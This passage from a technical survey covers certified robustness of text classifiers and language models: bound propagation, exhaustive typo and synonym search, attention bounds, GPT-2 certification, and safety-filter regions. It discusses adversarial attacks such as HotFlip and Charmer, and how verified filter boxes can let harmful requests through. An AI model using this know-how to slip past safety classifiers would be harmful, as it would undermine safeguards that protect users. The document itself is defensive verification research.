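The region consists of all weighted averages of the corners. When k = 2, it contains every text with two changes. For example, making changes 1 and 2 together gives the vector x₀ + (p₁ − x₀) + (p₂ − x₀), which is halfway between the corners x₀ + 2(p₁ − x₀) and x₀ + 2(p₂ − x₀). The same argument works for any k, with an average of k corners.

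In the ten-word example, the worst corner doubles the size of the most damaging change, which lowers the score by 1.0, to 0.1. This is still above 0, so the proof succeeds. The corner matches no text, because replacing a word moves it only as far as its substitute, so the lower limit of 0.1 is below the true minimum of 0.3.

The method uses the simplex only for the first layer. It evaluates that layer at each corner, takes the smallest and largest result for each neuron, and continues with ordinary IBP. These limits are exact because a linear function over the simplex reaches its extremes at corners and the activation function preserves their order. The number of corners depends on how many single changes exist, not on k. Certifying six changes therefore takes no more computation than certifying one, though it is less likely to succeed.

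### Attack, search and proof on the same classifiers

Exhaustive search runs the network on every allowed text, so it is both sound and complete for a finite set of variants. Its only drawback is the number of runs. Huang and colleagues kept that number manageable by allowing each letter only one possible typo, a neighbouring key on an American keyboard. They used single sentences from film reviews in the SST collection.

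Even so, the number of texts to check grew quickly. The sentence with the most variants had 205 possible typos, which gives 206 texts with at most one typo, counting the original. There are 21,116 texts with at most two typos and 1,436,026 with at most three. The exhaustive search stopped at three typos, since allowing four would have given about 73 million texts.

The typo classifier had one convolutional layer with 100 filters, followed by an average over all positions and a final linear layer. Huang and colleagues trained it in four ways. They also trained a similar word-level classifier, for which they allowed up to three synonym substitutions. The attack was HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose damaging substitutions.

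| Training | Ordinary accuracy, typos | Attack accuracy, typos | Exhaustive accuracy, typos | Attack accuracy, synonyms | Exhaustive accuracy, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Data augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Against attacks | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

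Exhaustive search showed that the typo classifier trained against attacks was correct under every allowed typo for only 25.8% of the sentences. When tested with the HotFlip attack, it had seemed as robust as the IBP-trained classifier, and its accuracy on unaltered sentences was almost five points higher. HotFlip had missed a damaging typo for about half of the test set. For example, it failed to change the label of "you've seen them a million times", but replacing "seen" with "sern" changed it.

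The attack accuracy of 74.9% was misleading partly because HotFlip had also supplied the training examples, so the network had learned to withstand the same search used to test it. For the IBP-trained network, the HotFlip attack and exhaustive search both gave an accuracy of 73.1%. IBP certified a comparable share of the sentences with two forward passes through most of the network, while exhaustive search needed up to 1.4 million.

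The differences were much smaller for synonyms. No sentence had more than 5,136 variants, and the network trained against attacks scored only 2.2 points higher under attack than under exhaustive search. IBP training still gave the highest exhaustive accuracy, but it led training against attacks by 1.9 points, compared with 47.3 for typos. For news articles with up to two typos, the lead was 5.5 points. The case for proof over testing is therefore strongest where there are too many variants for an attack to cover well, which is also where exhaustive search becomes impossible.

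### Insertions and deletions

Both 2019 methods assume the text's length stays fixed. Deleting the third letter of a sentence moves every later letter up one position, so the boxes for those positions no longer contain the right embeddings. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions as an open problem.

Goyal and colleagues describe ARC, an early method for recurrent networks, in their survey. The user specifies a set of string transformations, such as removing filler words or repeating a word, and ARC encloses the results in boxes and applies IBP. The transformations cannot include arbitrary edits at any position. Classifiers that vote over randomly shortened copies of a text, as in *AdaptDel* (2025), can be certified against arbitrary insertions and deletions, but these certificates rely on random samples.

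*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presented the first deterministic certificates for arbitrary character edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. The paper's method, LipsLev, bounds how much any one edit can change the output instead of enclosing the edited texts in a region.

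Let g(S) be the lead of the correct class over its closest rival on text S, and suppose that one edit can never change a lead by more than G. After k edits, the lead is still at least g(S) − kG. The label is therefore safe for every k up to

⌊g(S)/G⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the lead is 2.7 and G is 1, no two edits can change the label. One forward pass gives g(S), and G is a property of the network that has to be computed only once.

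Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound G by tracking the effect of an edit through the layers. Inside the network a text is a sequence of vectors, so they need a distance between sequences that may contain different numbers of vectors. In their distance, replacing a vector a with b counts as the length of a − b, and inserting or deleting a counts as the length of a. One character edit therefore moves the sequence of embeddings by at most the largest of these amounts over the alphabet. Each later layer can multiply the distance by at most a factor that depends on its weights, and G is at most the product of all these factors.

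In an ordinary network, this product is far too large. On SST, ordinary training gave values of G from 129 to 2,850, depending on how vector length is measured, and a certified accuracy of zero. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by its factor during training, which keeps G at or below 1.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LipsLev with exhaustive search and with a version of IBP that they had adapted to handle insertions and deletions. They used networks with a single convolutional layer. For each data set, these are the results for the network on which LipsLev certified the most texts:

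| Data set | Ordinary accuracy | Exhaustive accuracy, 1 edit | IBP certified, 1 edit | LipsLev certified, 1 edit | Attack accuracy, 2 edits | LipsLev certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
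| Fake news (50 articles) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

LipsLev is much faster than exhaustive search. For one edit, exhaustive search took an average of 979 seconds per fake-news article, and LipsLev took 0.014 seconds. With every character available at every position, an SST sentence has up to 33,742 variants at distance 1, compared with 206 in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Exhaustive search for two edits timed out on all four data sets. The adapted IBP was less accurate than exhaustive search and also slower, because it too has to process every variant in the first part of the network. For a single edit, exhaustive search is the better choice whenever a few minutes per text are acceptable.

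The certificates are weak except on fake news, where the articles are long. One character probably matters less in a longer text, and on AG News and SST the certified texts were longer on average than the others. On IMDB, LipsLev fails to certify more than half of the reviews whose classification no single-character edit can change. The networks built for LipsLev also have poor accuracy on unedited text. On SST they stayed below 70%, whereas ordinary training reached 86–89% on a validation set.

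A side experiment shows why certified accuracy should be reported with ordinary accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues penalised large values of G during training instead of fixing G at 1. With a heavy penalty, one network reached a certified accuracy of 55.7% on SST, far above LipsLev's figure. But it labelled only 56.2% of unaltered sentences correctly, about the same as a program that gives every sentence the same label. No substitution can change that program's output, so it is perfectly robust, but it is useless as a classifier.

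Unlike HotFlip, the more recent attack Charmer, which gave the upper limits here, missed almost nothing for single edits. Its attack accuracy was within 0.2 points of exhaustive accuracy on all twelve networks. These networks had not been trained against Charmer, and its results for two edits could not be checked. A good attack can therefore come very close to the true robust accuracy, but confirming this requires exhaustive search or a tight certificate.

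### From characters to tokens

LipsLev has not yet led to certificates for modern language models. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity, still describes it as a first step for text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three main obstacles: transformers have no finite bound on their sensitivity without changes to their design, their tokenizers group characters into tokens before the network processes them, and transformers that read single characters instead classify text poorly.

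Tokenizers complicate certification because a small change in spelling can split a word into quite different tokens. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), across five tokenizer families, character edits changed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as word edits at the same noise level. With the Llama tokenizer, character edits caused token changes equal to 69% of the original length, compared with 11% for word edits. A certificate that covers two changed tokens may therefore not cover a single typo.

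A certificate for character substitutions would need a limit on how many tokens one edit can change. *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (2026) proves such limits for byte-pair encoding, a common type of tokenizer that builds tokens by merging neighbouring pieces according to a list of rules. If the rules meet a condition on their order, replacing one character changes at most F₂ₘ₊₁ tokens, where m is the number of rules and Fₖ is the kth Fibonacci number (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, …). That is 2 tokens for one rule but 10,946 for ten rules. Practical tokenizers have tens of thousands of rules, so this general limit is far too large to combine with a certified radius of one or two tokens. The true worst case may be much smaller, since the worst family of rules in the paper reaches only 3m − 4 tokens for one edit.

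### Reducing the number of cases

Exhaustive search avoids these obstacles because it treats the tokenizer and the network as a single function and checks only the final label, but the number of variants makes it difficult. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) reduces that number by placing a simple filter in front of the classifier. The filter sorts common words into groups and replaces each word with its group's representative, which is the most frequent member. It also replaces a typo with the representative of a word that the typo could have come from. For example, "aet" could come from "at" or "abet", and the filter treats it as "at", which is more common.

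Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one typo in every word, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbours, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants, and an SST sentence has about 10⁹⁷ on average. In the two data sets for which the paper gives the distribution, most sentences had fewer than nine distinct versions after the filter. For 66% of SST sentences, all variants became identical. Running the classifier on each distinct version therefore checks every variant of the sentence.

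This made exact results possible for BERT, a leading transformer language model of its time that was far too large for IBP. On average over six tasks, the filtered system was correct under every allowed typo for 71.3% of the examples. Jones and colleagues counted the rare inputs with more than 10,000 versions as failures. Without the filter, BERT scored 86.2% on unaltered text and 6.6% under a simple attack. The filter lowered accuracy on unaltered text to 76.1%, because the classifier can no longer distinguish words in the same group.

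The number of forward passes depends only on the filter, so the same method would work for a much larger classifier. But it only works for edits that a filter can undo without destroying the meaning. Jia and colleagues considered giving all linked synonyms a single embedding but rejected the idea because chains of neighbours put "good" and "bad" in the same group. For typos, the guarantee covers only edits that leave the first and last letters of each word in place. It covers "thae mvie wis misreable" but not "th movie as miserable", in which "the" has lost its last letter and "was" its first.

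## Bound propagation in transformers and over long contexts

A proof about a continuous region, unlike an exhaustive search, has to bound every operation between the embeddings and the output. In transformers, these operations include attention, which simpler networks lack and which lets each token take in information from other tokens. Bounds on attention are loose, and they get looser with each layer.

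### Products of uncertain numbers

For every token, an attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query q with the key kⱼ of each token j, which gives a score

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the value vectors under these weights.

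Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other (queries by keys, and softmax weights by values), whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them by fixed weights. Suppose moving one word's embedding changes a query to q = 1 + a and a key to k = 1 − a, where a can be anything from −1 to 1. The product is 1 − a², which never exceeds 1. IBP bounds q and k separately, each within [0, 2], so its upper bound on the product is 4.

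Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verifier for these networks. They enclose each product between two planes, which are linear and so fit into the CROWN method. If x lies in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y], then (x − lₓ)(u_y − y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·u_y.

The same argument with the other two limits gives another valid plane, xy ≤ l_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓ·l_y. In the example the two planes are 2q and 2k, and each can reach 4, so neither improves on IBP. But their average, q + k, always equals 2.

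Any blend of two valid planes is also valid. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use gradient descent to choose the blend that gives the best final bound. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) start from the smaller of the two planes at each point and express it with a ReLU. Replacing that ReLU with a line of adjustable slope again produces a blend.

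### Weights that must sum to one

If IBP has found that each score sⱼ lies in [lⱼ, uⱼ], the softmax weight wⱼ has these limits:

lower limit of wⱼ = exp(lⱼ) / (exp(lⱼ) + the sum of exp(uₖ) over the other tokens k)

upper limit of wⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / (exp(uⱼ) + the sum of exp(lₖ) over the other tokens k)

An attention weight is smallest when its own score is as low as possible and all the other scores are as high as possible. Each limit is exact for one weight taken alone, but the weights can't all reach their limits at once because they have to sum to one.

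If three tokens have attention scores s between 0 and 0.693, then exp(s) lies between 1 and 2, and each softmax weight lies between 1/5 (0.2) and 2/4 (0.5). When all three tokens have the value 10, the output is exactly 10, because the weights sum to 1. IBP bounds each weighted value separately and gives [6, 15], because it allows weights that sum to anything from 0.6 to 1.5.

Restoring the constraint that the three weights sum to one removes most of the error. With values of 1, 2 and 4, IBP's lower limit for the output is 1.4. The constraint raises that limit to 1.9, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but no scores in the allowed ranges produce those weights. The first weight can reach 0.5 only when the other two are both 0.25, which gives the true minimum of 2.0.

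Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found a fast way to compute this true minimum. They prove that it always occurs with every score at one end of its range, which leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K tokens. They also prove that the minimizing combination gives the tokens with the smallest values their highest scores and the rest their lowest. The method therefore sorts the tokens by value and compares only the K + 1 possible cutoffs between the two groups. The example has four cutoffs, with outputs of 2.33, 2, 2 and 2.33.

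With this minimum, a CROWN-style verifier certified many more images for small image classifiers with attention. For classifiers telling handwritten zeros from ones, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that it could certify rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose from 3.3% to only 12.9%.

No method that uses only the separate score intervals can give a tighter bound, so any further gain requires tracking how the scores depend on one another. This matters more as the input gets longer. In a test on synthetic attention models, the exact softmax method certified 18.0% of cases with four tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more.

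Attention also spreads uncertainty across the text, so even if only one word's embedding can vary, the vectors at all positions become uncertain after the first attention layer. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector between layers, adds a division by another uncertain quantity. Shi and colleagues removed this division from their models to get tighter bounds, and ordinary accuracy stayed about the same.

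### Certified radii shrink with depth

Shi and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers with one to three layers and measured how far they could move the embedding of a single word while still proving that the label stays the same. They compared this certified radius with the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the label. No larger region can be safe, so the distance is an upper limit on the true radius. These are the averages for ten Yelp reviews of at most 32 tokens, with the same maximum change in every coordinate:

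| Layers | Certified radius, IBP | Certified radius, plane bounds | Distance to nearest damaging word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.043 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.013 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.006 | 0.187 |

IBP's certified radius falls by a factor of several hundred or more with each layer. The radius from the plane bounds shrinks much more slowly, but it still falls from 27% of the upper limit to 3%. Damaging words are no closer to the original words in the deeper models, which suggests that most of the decline comes from looser bounds, not more fragile networks. In a related test, perturbing two words at once roughly halved the certified radius. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

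DeepT, which followed in 2021, propagates zonotopes through the network. It could certify long sentences in which every word might change to any of its synonyms. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepT is considerably faster than the method of Shi and colleagues but does not give better results than that method's backward form.

Progress since then has been modest for this kind of specification. On three-layer Yelp models, the blended planes increased the average certified radius by about 9%, from 0.0103 to 0.0112. Checking one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the fixed planes. The radius still fell with depth, from 0.0275 for one layer to 0.0112 for three. Liu and colleagues tested their version on ten models, including TinyBERT, a compressed form of BERT. They report tighter bounds on most of the 1,400 tasks, but their version also took longer.

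### Certificates for fairness and toxicity

Depth matters less if the region is small. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) verified deeper transformers by arranging the embeddings before training the rest of the model. One model predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They aimed to prove that replacing "male" with "female", or any other gendered word with a related one, never changes the prediction. They trained the embeddings to place gendered words close together, after which the largest coordinate difference between "male" and "female" was 0.0003.

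The verifier moved every word in the sentence at once and searched for the largest radius for which it could find a proof. It certified the sentence as fair if that radius was at least 0.0003. It certified all 20 sentences for a model with eight transformer blocks and 20% of them for a model with ten. Both models predicted income correctly for 88% of the test data. A three-block classifier of toxic comments had an accuracy of 91%, and the verifier certified 75% of its sentences.

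The drop from 100% to 20% could come from looser bounds in the deeper network, because the verification method is incomplete. It therefore does not establish Chen and colleagues' interpretation that the ten-block model is less fair. An attack that found a gender swap that changes the model's prediction would show that the model is unfair on that sentence.

The guarantee for the eight-block model covers only the listed words, and it holds largely because the embeddings make these words almost indistinguishable. A model can still treat men and women differently based on other details, such as occupation. Pulling word embeddings together can also erase distinctions that matter. In the toxicity model, the list of bad words included "gay", so training placed this ordinary word close to insults.

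### A next-token check on GPT-2

All the models above are classifiers. The largest language model that researchers have checked from input to output appears to be GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when every coordinate of every input embedding can move by up to 0.002.

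Their method extends zonotopes to allow products of the shared variables, so in the earlier example it would keep 1 − a² as a formula. It also tracks equations, including the one that makes the softmax weights sum to one. In their example, three attention weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The first two intervals touch at 0.5, so the intervals alone cannot prove that the first token gets the most attention. But the weights sum to one and the third is at least 0.2, so the first two sum to at most 0.8. Since the first is at least 0.5, the second is at most 0.3, and the first token always leads by at least 0.2.

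These formulas grow too quickly to carry through many layers, so for the deeper layers Zhang and colleagues approximate the whole network up to that point by a linear function at the original input and add a remainder to cover the error.

Among the 20 tokens that were most likely for the original input, the top token provably kept its lead for 45 of 50 inputs (90%). Attacks changed the top token among those 20 for the other five inputs, so 90% is the highest possible result. With all 50,257 tokens included, the top token provably kept its lead for 20 of 50 inputs (40%). The result is lower because the method uses a conservative bound for the remaining 50,237 tokens.

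Two limitations make this much less than a proof that GPT-2 is robust. Zhang and colleagues estimate the remainder from random samples and double it for safety, so a certificate could be false if the worst case lies beyond that margin. They found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a small version of BERT, which is good evidence but not a proof. They also derive a rigorous remainder, but in a four-layer test network it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one.

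The region is also tiny. A change of 0.002 is about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region contains no prompt except the original. Someone who can only type text could therefore learn everything the certificate guarantees from one forward pass. Zhang and colleagues also tried much wider regions, built around five paraphrases of a sentence, but only for the first attention layer of the small BERT model.

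Their strictest results concern single parts of GPT-2. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and earlier researchers had identified two in the first layer as detectors of repeated words. With changes of up to 0.0005, one of these heads provably kept giving the most attention to the same token for all 60 test sentences, while the other provably did so for only one. These proofs do not use the sampled remainder.

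Bounds on attention heads loosen quickly with depth here too. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the new method certified 70.2% of cases at a change of 0.001, close to the upper limit of 72.7% set by attacks. In the second layer, it certified 47.9%, against an upper limit of 78.1%. CROWN's rate fell from 43.5% in the first layer to 0.2% in the second. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the new method certified 41.1% of cases at a change of 0.0005, against an upper limit of 90.9%, and took about 45 minutes per input.

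Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified, because standard verifiers keep all the weights and bounds on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted methods from large-scale training to spread them over several processors in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. This allows larger networks to be verified but doesn't make the bounds tighter.

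### Contexts of unlimited length

The verifiers above work on inputs of a fixed length, and their cost rises with it. An attacker may be able to add a great deal of text to a model's context. In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar studied whether IBP can cover contexts of any length. They used recurrent networks such as Mamba, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size and update it at every token. Each number h in the memory changes according to

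new h = a·h + u,

where a, between 0 and 1, controls how much the network remembers and u is the new information. Both depend on the current and preceding few tokens.

In this update, a larger h always leads to a larger new h, because a is never negative. The highest possible memory value therefore comes from taking the highest value at every earlier step, and the same holds for the lowest. Once IBP has limits for a and u at each step, the memory box is exact, however long the text. For example, if a is 0.5 and u can vary by ±ε, the box settles at ±2ε, and an attacker who always pushes u in the same direction can get arbitrarily close to that limit.

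The bounds for a and u can still be very loose. In ordinary trained networks, interval bound propagation (IBP) overstated the effect of small changes by a factor of about 500 to 180,000. The factor stayed roughly constant as the context grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens. After training with IBP, the factor was about 2.

Box bounds become very loose in networks whose memory rotates. In Xie and Alanwar's example, each step rotates a pair of memory values by 45 degrees and shrinks its length by 15%. An upright square that encloses a square turned by 45 degrees has sides about 41% longer, so even with the shrinking, the box grows by 20% per step. If the input varies by ε, the memory never strays more than 4.7ε from its original value, but IBP's bound after 50 tokens is about 22,700ε.

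A disk avoids this problem because it keeps its shape when it turns. Xie and Alanwar tested both shapes on the same trained networks. With boxes, IBP overstated the effect of small changes by a factor of about 10⁶⁵ on a film review with no extra context. With disks, the factor was about 5,000 to 6,000 at every context length. Boxes also failed on LSTM and GRU networks, whose updates depend on the memory itself. The boxes could not certify any change to a token 128 or more positions before the end.

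### What was certified and which training runs failed

The certificates for unlimited contexts apply to a known passage repeated any number of times before a film review. The attacker may replace words with synonyms in the review and in every copy of the passage, and the replacements can differ between copies. As copies accumulate, the possible memory states settle into a fixed box. A larger box that contains the empty memory, this fixed box and all the states reached along the way covers any number of copies, including none.

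In the first series of experiments, IBP training on reviews of up to 512 tokens failed to produce such certificates. Mamba and a simpler design called minGRU lost their certificates when the context became infinitely long. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was also low, at 62–68%.

Memory values that change very slowly caused most of the failures. In these two designs, new information enters with a factor of 1 − a. If a is 0.9999, the memory box reaches only about 5% of its final width after 512 tokens. The box therefore stays narrow during training on short reviews but becomes wide in a long context. Training can even lower the loss by slowing the memory further.

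For the second series, Xie and Alanwar added the bound for all numbers of copies to the training loss and limited how slowly the memory could change. The minGRU network then had a certified accuracy of 72.2% for every number of copies, 2.8 points lower than for the reviews alone, and lost almost no ordinary accuracy. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates, but in two of the three training runs its ordinary accuracy fell below the 78% minimum the researchers had set.

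A network that loses information quickly is easier to certify. When 4,096 neutral tokens followed the review, the networks with limited memory retained no detectable trace of it. The guarantee depends on knowing the passage in advance. Xie and Alanwar tried to certify contexts made of any tokens from a small set. With a set of one token, repeated any number of times, they certified 85.5% of reviews for Mamba and 75.7% for minGRU, but with sets of eight or 64 tokens they certified none. The method does not cover text inserted into or deleted from the review.

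### Generating more than one token

When a model writes an answer, each new token becomes part of the next input. If the software always picks the most likely token, and the verifier proves that the same token scores highest for every input in the region, then that token is certain and verification can continue with the longer text. If the score limits of the top two tokens overlap, either could come next, so the verifier must check both continuations.

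The number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. If two tokens remain possible at each step, a 20-token answer has 2²⁰ branches, or about a million. Even if only one step in ten is ambiguous, a 300-token answer has 2³⁰, or about a billion. Many of these branches may be impossible and appear only because the bounds are loose, but the verifier cannot discard them without a proof.

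A certified share that is high for one token can be too low for a whole answer. If each step had an independent 99% chance of having a single provable winner, only 5% of 300-token answers would avoid branching. At GPT-2's 40%, about one in 10,000 ten-token answers would avoid it. Real steps are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the problem. The GPT-2 check on 20 candidate tokens took about 18 seconds, so checking a 300-token answer would take at least 90 minutes, even without branching.

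A verifier could merge branches by enclosing the embeddings of all possible next tokens in a box, as in the certificates for word substitution. This limits the number of branches but widens the region at every step. If "yes" and "no" are both possible, later bounds must cover the continuations of both. If the software picks tokens at random instead, every token with a non-zero probability is possible from the start. The specification must then limit the probability of a bad answer, since it can rarely rule one out entirely.

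The check by Zhang and colleagues stops after one token, and none of the other verifiers described above generates text at all.

### Exact arithmetic and deployed models

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round nearly every result, so the network that runs is a slightly different function. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart. Subtracting first gives 1, so the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the result.

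Some certified regions are so small that rounding makes them meaningless. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the IBP radius for three layers was 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.1 are about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a region this small around one of them contains no others. Language models often run in the 16-bit format bfloat16, where the numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, nearly four times the change of 0.002 in the GPT-2 experiment.

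A verifier also makes rounding errors, which can lead to false proofs. It can avoid these by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Xie and Alanwar rechecked their main training results this way, and none of the certificates changed. The soundness theorem in Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's work on softmax assumes exact arithmetic, but most of their experiments used ordinary floating-point software.

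A verifier that rounds carefully can prove a result about the network computed in exact arithmetic, but not about the rounded network that users run. Xie and Alanwar therefore warn that their certificates do not cover deployed 32-bit networks, and they cite research showing that rounding alone can invalidate a certificate. Compressing the weights to eight or four bits widens the gap between the certified network and the deployed one, because it changes the function itself.

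One remedy is to prove a limit η on how far rounding can move any output score. If the top-scoring token's certified lead exceeds 2η, that token also scores highest in the deployed model, because rounding can lower its score by at most η and raise another token's by at most η. Proving such a limit for a deep transformer requires bounding how errors grow through every layer, which is the same difficulty that makes the original certificates loose.

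## Writing a safety property as a region of inputs or activations

A proof over a region is useful only if the region contains the right texts. For word substitutions, researchers can list the allowed changes and draw a box around them. No such list exists for "means the same as this question" or "is a harmful request", so someone has to decide which points belong in the region, and a verifier cannot check that decision.

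### Chains of similar words

Chains of permitted substitutes connect "good" to "bad". In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, Jia and colleagues found that such chains link 19,122 words into a single group, which contains these two as well as "excellent" and "terrible". Of the other 30,878 words, 24,389 had no substitutes.

Each link joins two words with similar meanings, but the small differences add up along the chain. If a classifier had to give every word the same label as its substitutes, it would have to give "good" and "bad" the same label too. No useful classifier can therefore satisfy this specification around every one-word review. (In longer texts, the rule against improbable substitutes breaks some of the links.)

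If every point in a continuous space had to share its label with all points within a distance ε, the label could never change anywhere. Verifiers avoid this by requiring a constant label only within regions around chosen examples. The value of the proofs then depends on how many new texts fall inside these regions.

### Boxes around paraphrases

Casadio and colleagues measured this on the two data sets from the VNN-COMP text tasks, questions about a chatbot's identity and medical queries. As in those tasks, a small classifier reads sentence embeddings of 30 numbers. They drew regions in the embedding space in three ways:

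- a cube of fixed size around each sentence;
- a single box around all the sentences of a class, trimmed until it contained no training sentence from the other class;
- a box around each sentence and its automatically generated variants.

The variants included typos, deleted or reordered words, and rewrites by a language model. For example, the question "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six word-level variants of it give seven points to enclose in a box. Before drawing each box, the researchers rotated the axes to match the directions in which the points varied most, which makes the box tighter. The smallest convex shape around the points would be tighter still, but the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

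They then generated 144,500 variants of the identity questions and 11,209 variants of the medical queries, and counted how many fell inside at least one box. The table compares this coverage with the share of boxes that the verifier ERAN, which uses relaxations, could prove:

| Regions | Proved, identity | Variants inside, identity | Proved, medical | Variants inside, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
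| Cubes, ±0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ±0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box per class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no sentences besides the original ones. For medical queries, the success rate was 97.86%, but the cubes contained only 10 of the 11,209 variants. Cubes ten times as wide have 10³⁰ times the volume and contain many variants, but ERAN can verify hardly any of these larger cubes.

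Boxes fitted to the variants are easier to prove than the wider cubes, partly because of their shape. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 11.69% of the boxes for identity questions and 61.57% for medical queries, compared with 1.79% and 37.96% of the wider cubes. The medical boxes were easier to prove even though their average volume was about 200 times that of the cubes. Training the classifiers on the worst points in each box raised the shares to 45.12% and 82.24%. α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% of the medical boxes. Adding the variants to the training data without searching for the worst points did not have this effect, and for medical queries it lowered the share Marabou could prove to 38.22%.

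The coverage figures in the table count variants in any box, whether or not the verifier proved it. A later experiment, with variants of all three kinds, counted only variants in proved boxes. For the best classifiers, the verifier proved 21.89% of the identity boxes and 73.47% of the medical boxes, and these contained 21.65% and 70.6% of the variants. The number of variants counted equals the number generated to build the boxes, so they appear to be the same sentences. That would explain why the two pairs of figures are close. It would also mean that the coverage figures mostly reflect how many boxes the verifier proved and are little evidence of how well the boxes cover new wording. A medical question about a symptom missing from the training data could fall outside every box.

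### Sentences in the wrong box

Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between points in the embedding space and sentences with meanings. Sentences with different meanings can have embeddings close together, so a box can pass verification and still contain sentences with the wrong meaning, as well as points that match no text.

Automatic rewriting is one cause. The language model Vicuna rewrote "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. Two annotators checked 290 pairs of originals and variants. One judged that 20% of Vicuna's rewrites of identity sentences no longer had the right label, and the other put it at 24%. These percentages are rough because the annotators agreed poorly on individual sentences. In one pair, the original asked whether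 feeling emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human", and the rewrite asked whether it would "make it a machine or a person". Both annotators found the sentences similar in meaning, but the change from "you" to "it" means the rewrite is no longer about the chatbot.

To measure the consequences, Casadio and colleagues generated 40,270 variants of sentences that were not identity questions and checked whether any fell inside the proved boxes. In the worst case, three boxes contained at least one. They report this as 0.09% of all 3,400 boxes, but the verifier had proved only about 744, so the rate among proved boxes is about 0.4%. They found no such errors for medical queries. A finite sample can miss errors, so the true rates may be higher.

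One of the misplaced sentences was "You a chump". It lies in a verified box, so a correct proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it as a question about the chatbot's identity.

How serious such a mistake is depends on what the box is for. Casadio and colleagues propose placing a verified classifier in front of a language model to redirect sensitive questions to a simpler system with fixed answers. If a harmless sentence falls into a box of sensitive questions, the user gets an unhelpful reply, but if a dangerous request falls into a box of harmless ones, the classifier is guaranteed to let it through. It is therefore safer to prove properties of the class that the filter is meant to catch.

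The low error rates also reflect the choice of task. Both classifiers recognise a topic, and most small edits leave the topic of a sentence unchanged. But whether an edit is acceptable depends on the specification. The researchers counted negation as a harmless edit for identity questions, since "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about the chatbot's identity. They excluded it for medical queries because "no pain when straightening knee" may not be a medical complaint. For a property such as "this is safe medical advice", negation would often reverse the correct label, so an error rate measured on topics is weak evidence of how well boxes would work there.

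### Enclosing harmful activations

Another approach defines the region over the model's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer. By the last layer, the model has processed the whole text, so prompts with similar meanings may have similar activations there even if their wording differs.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) represents safety as a set of linear limits on an activation vector f:

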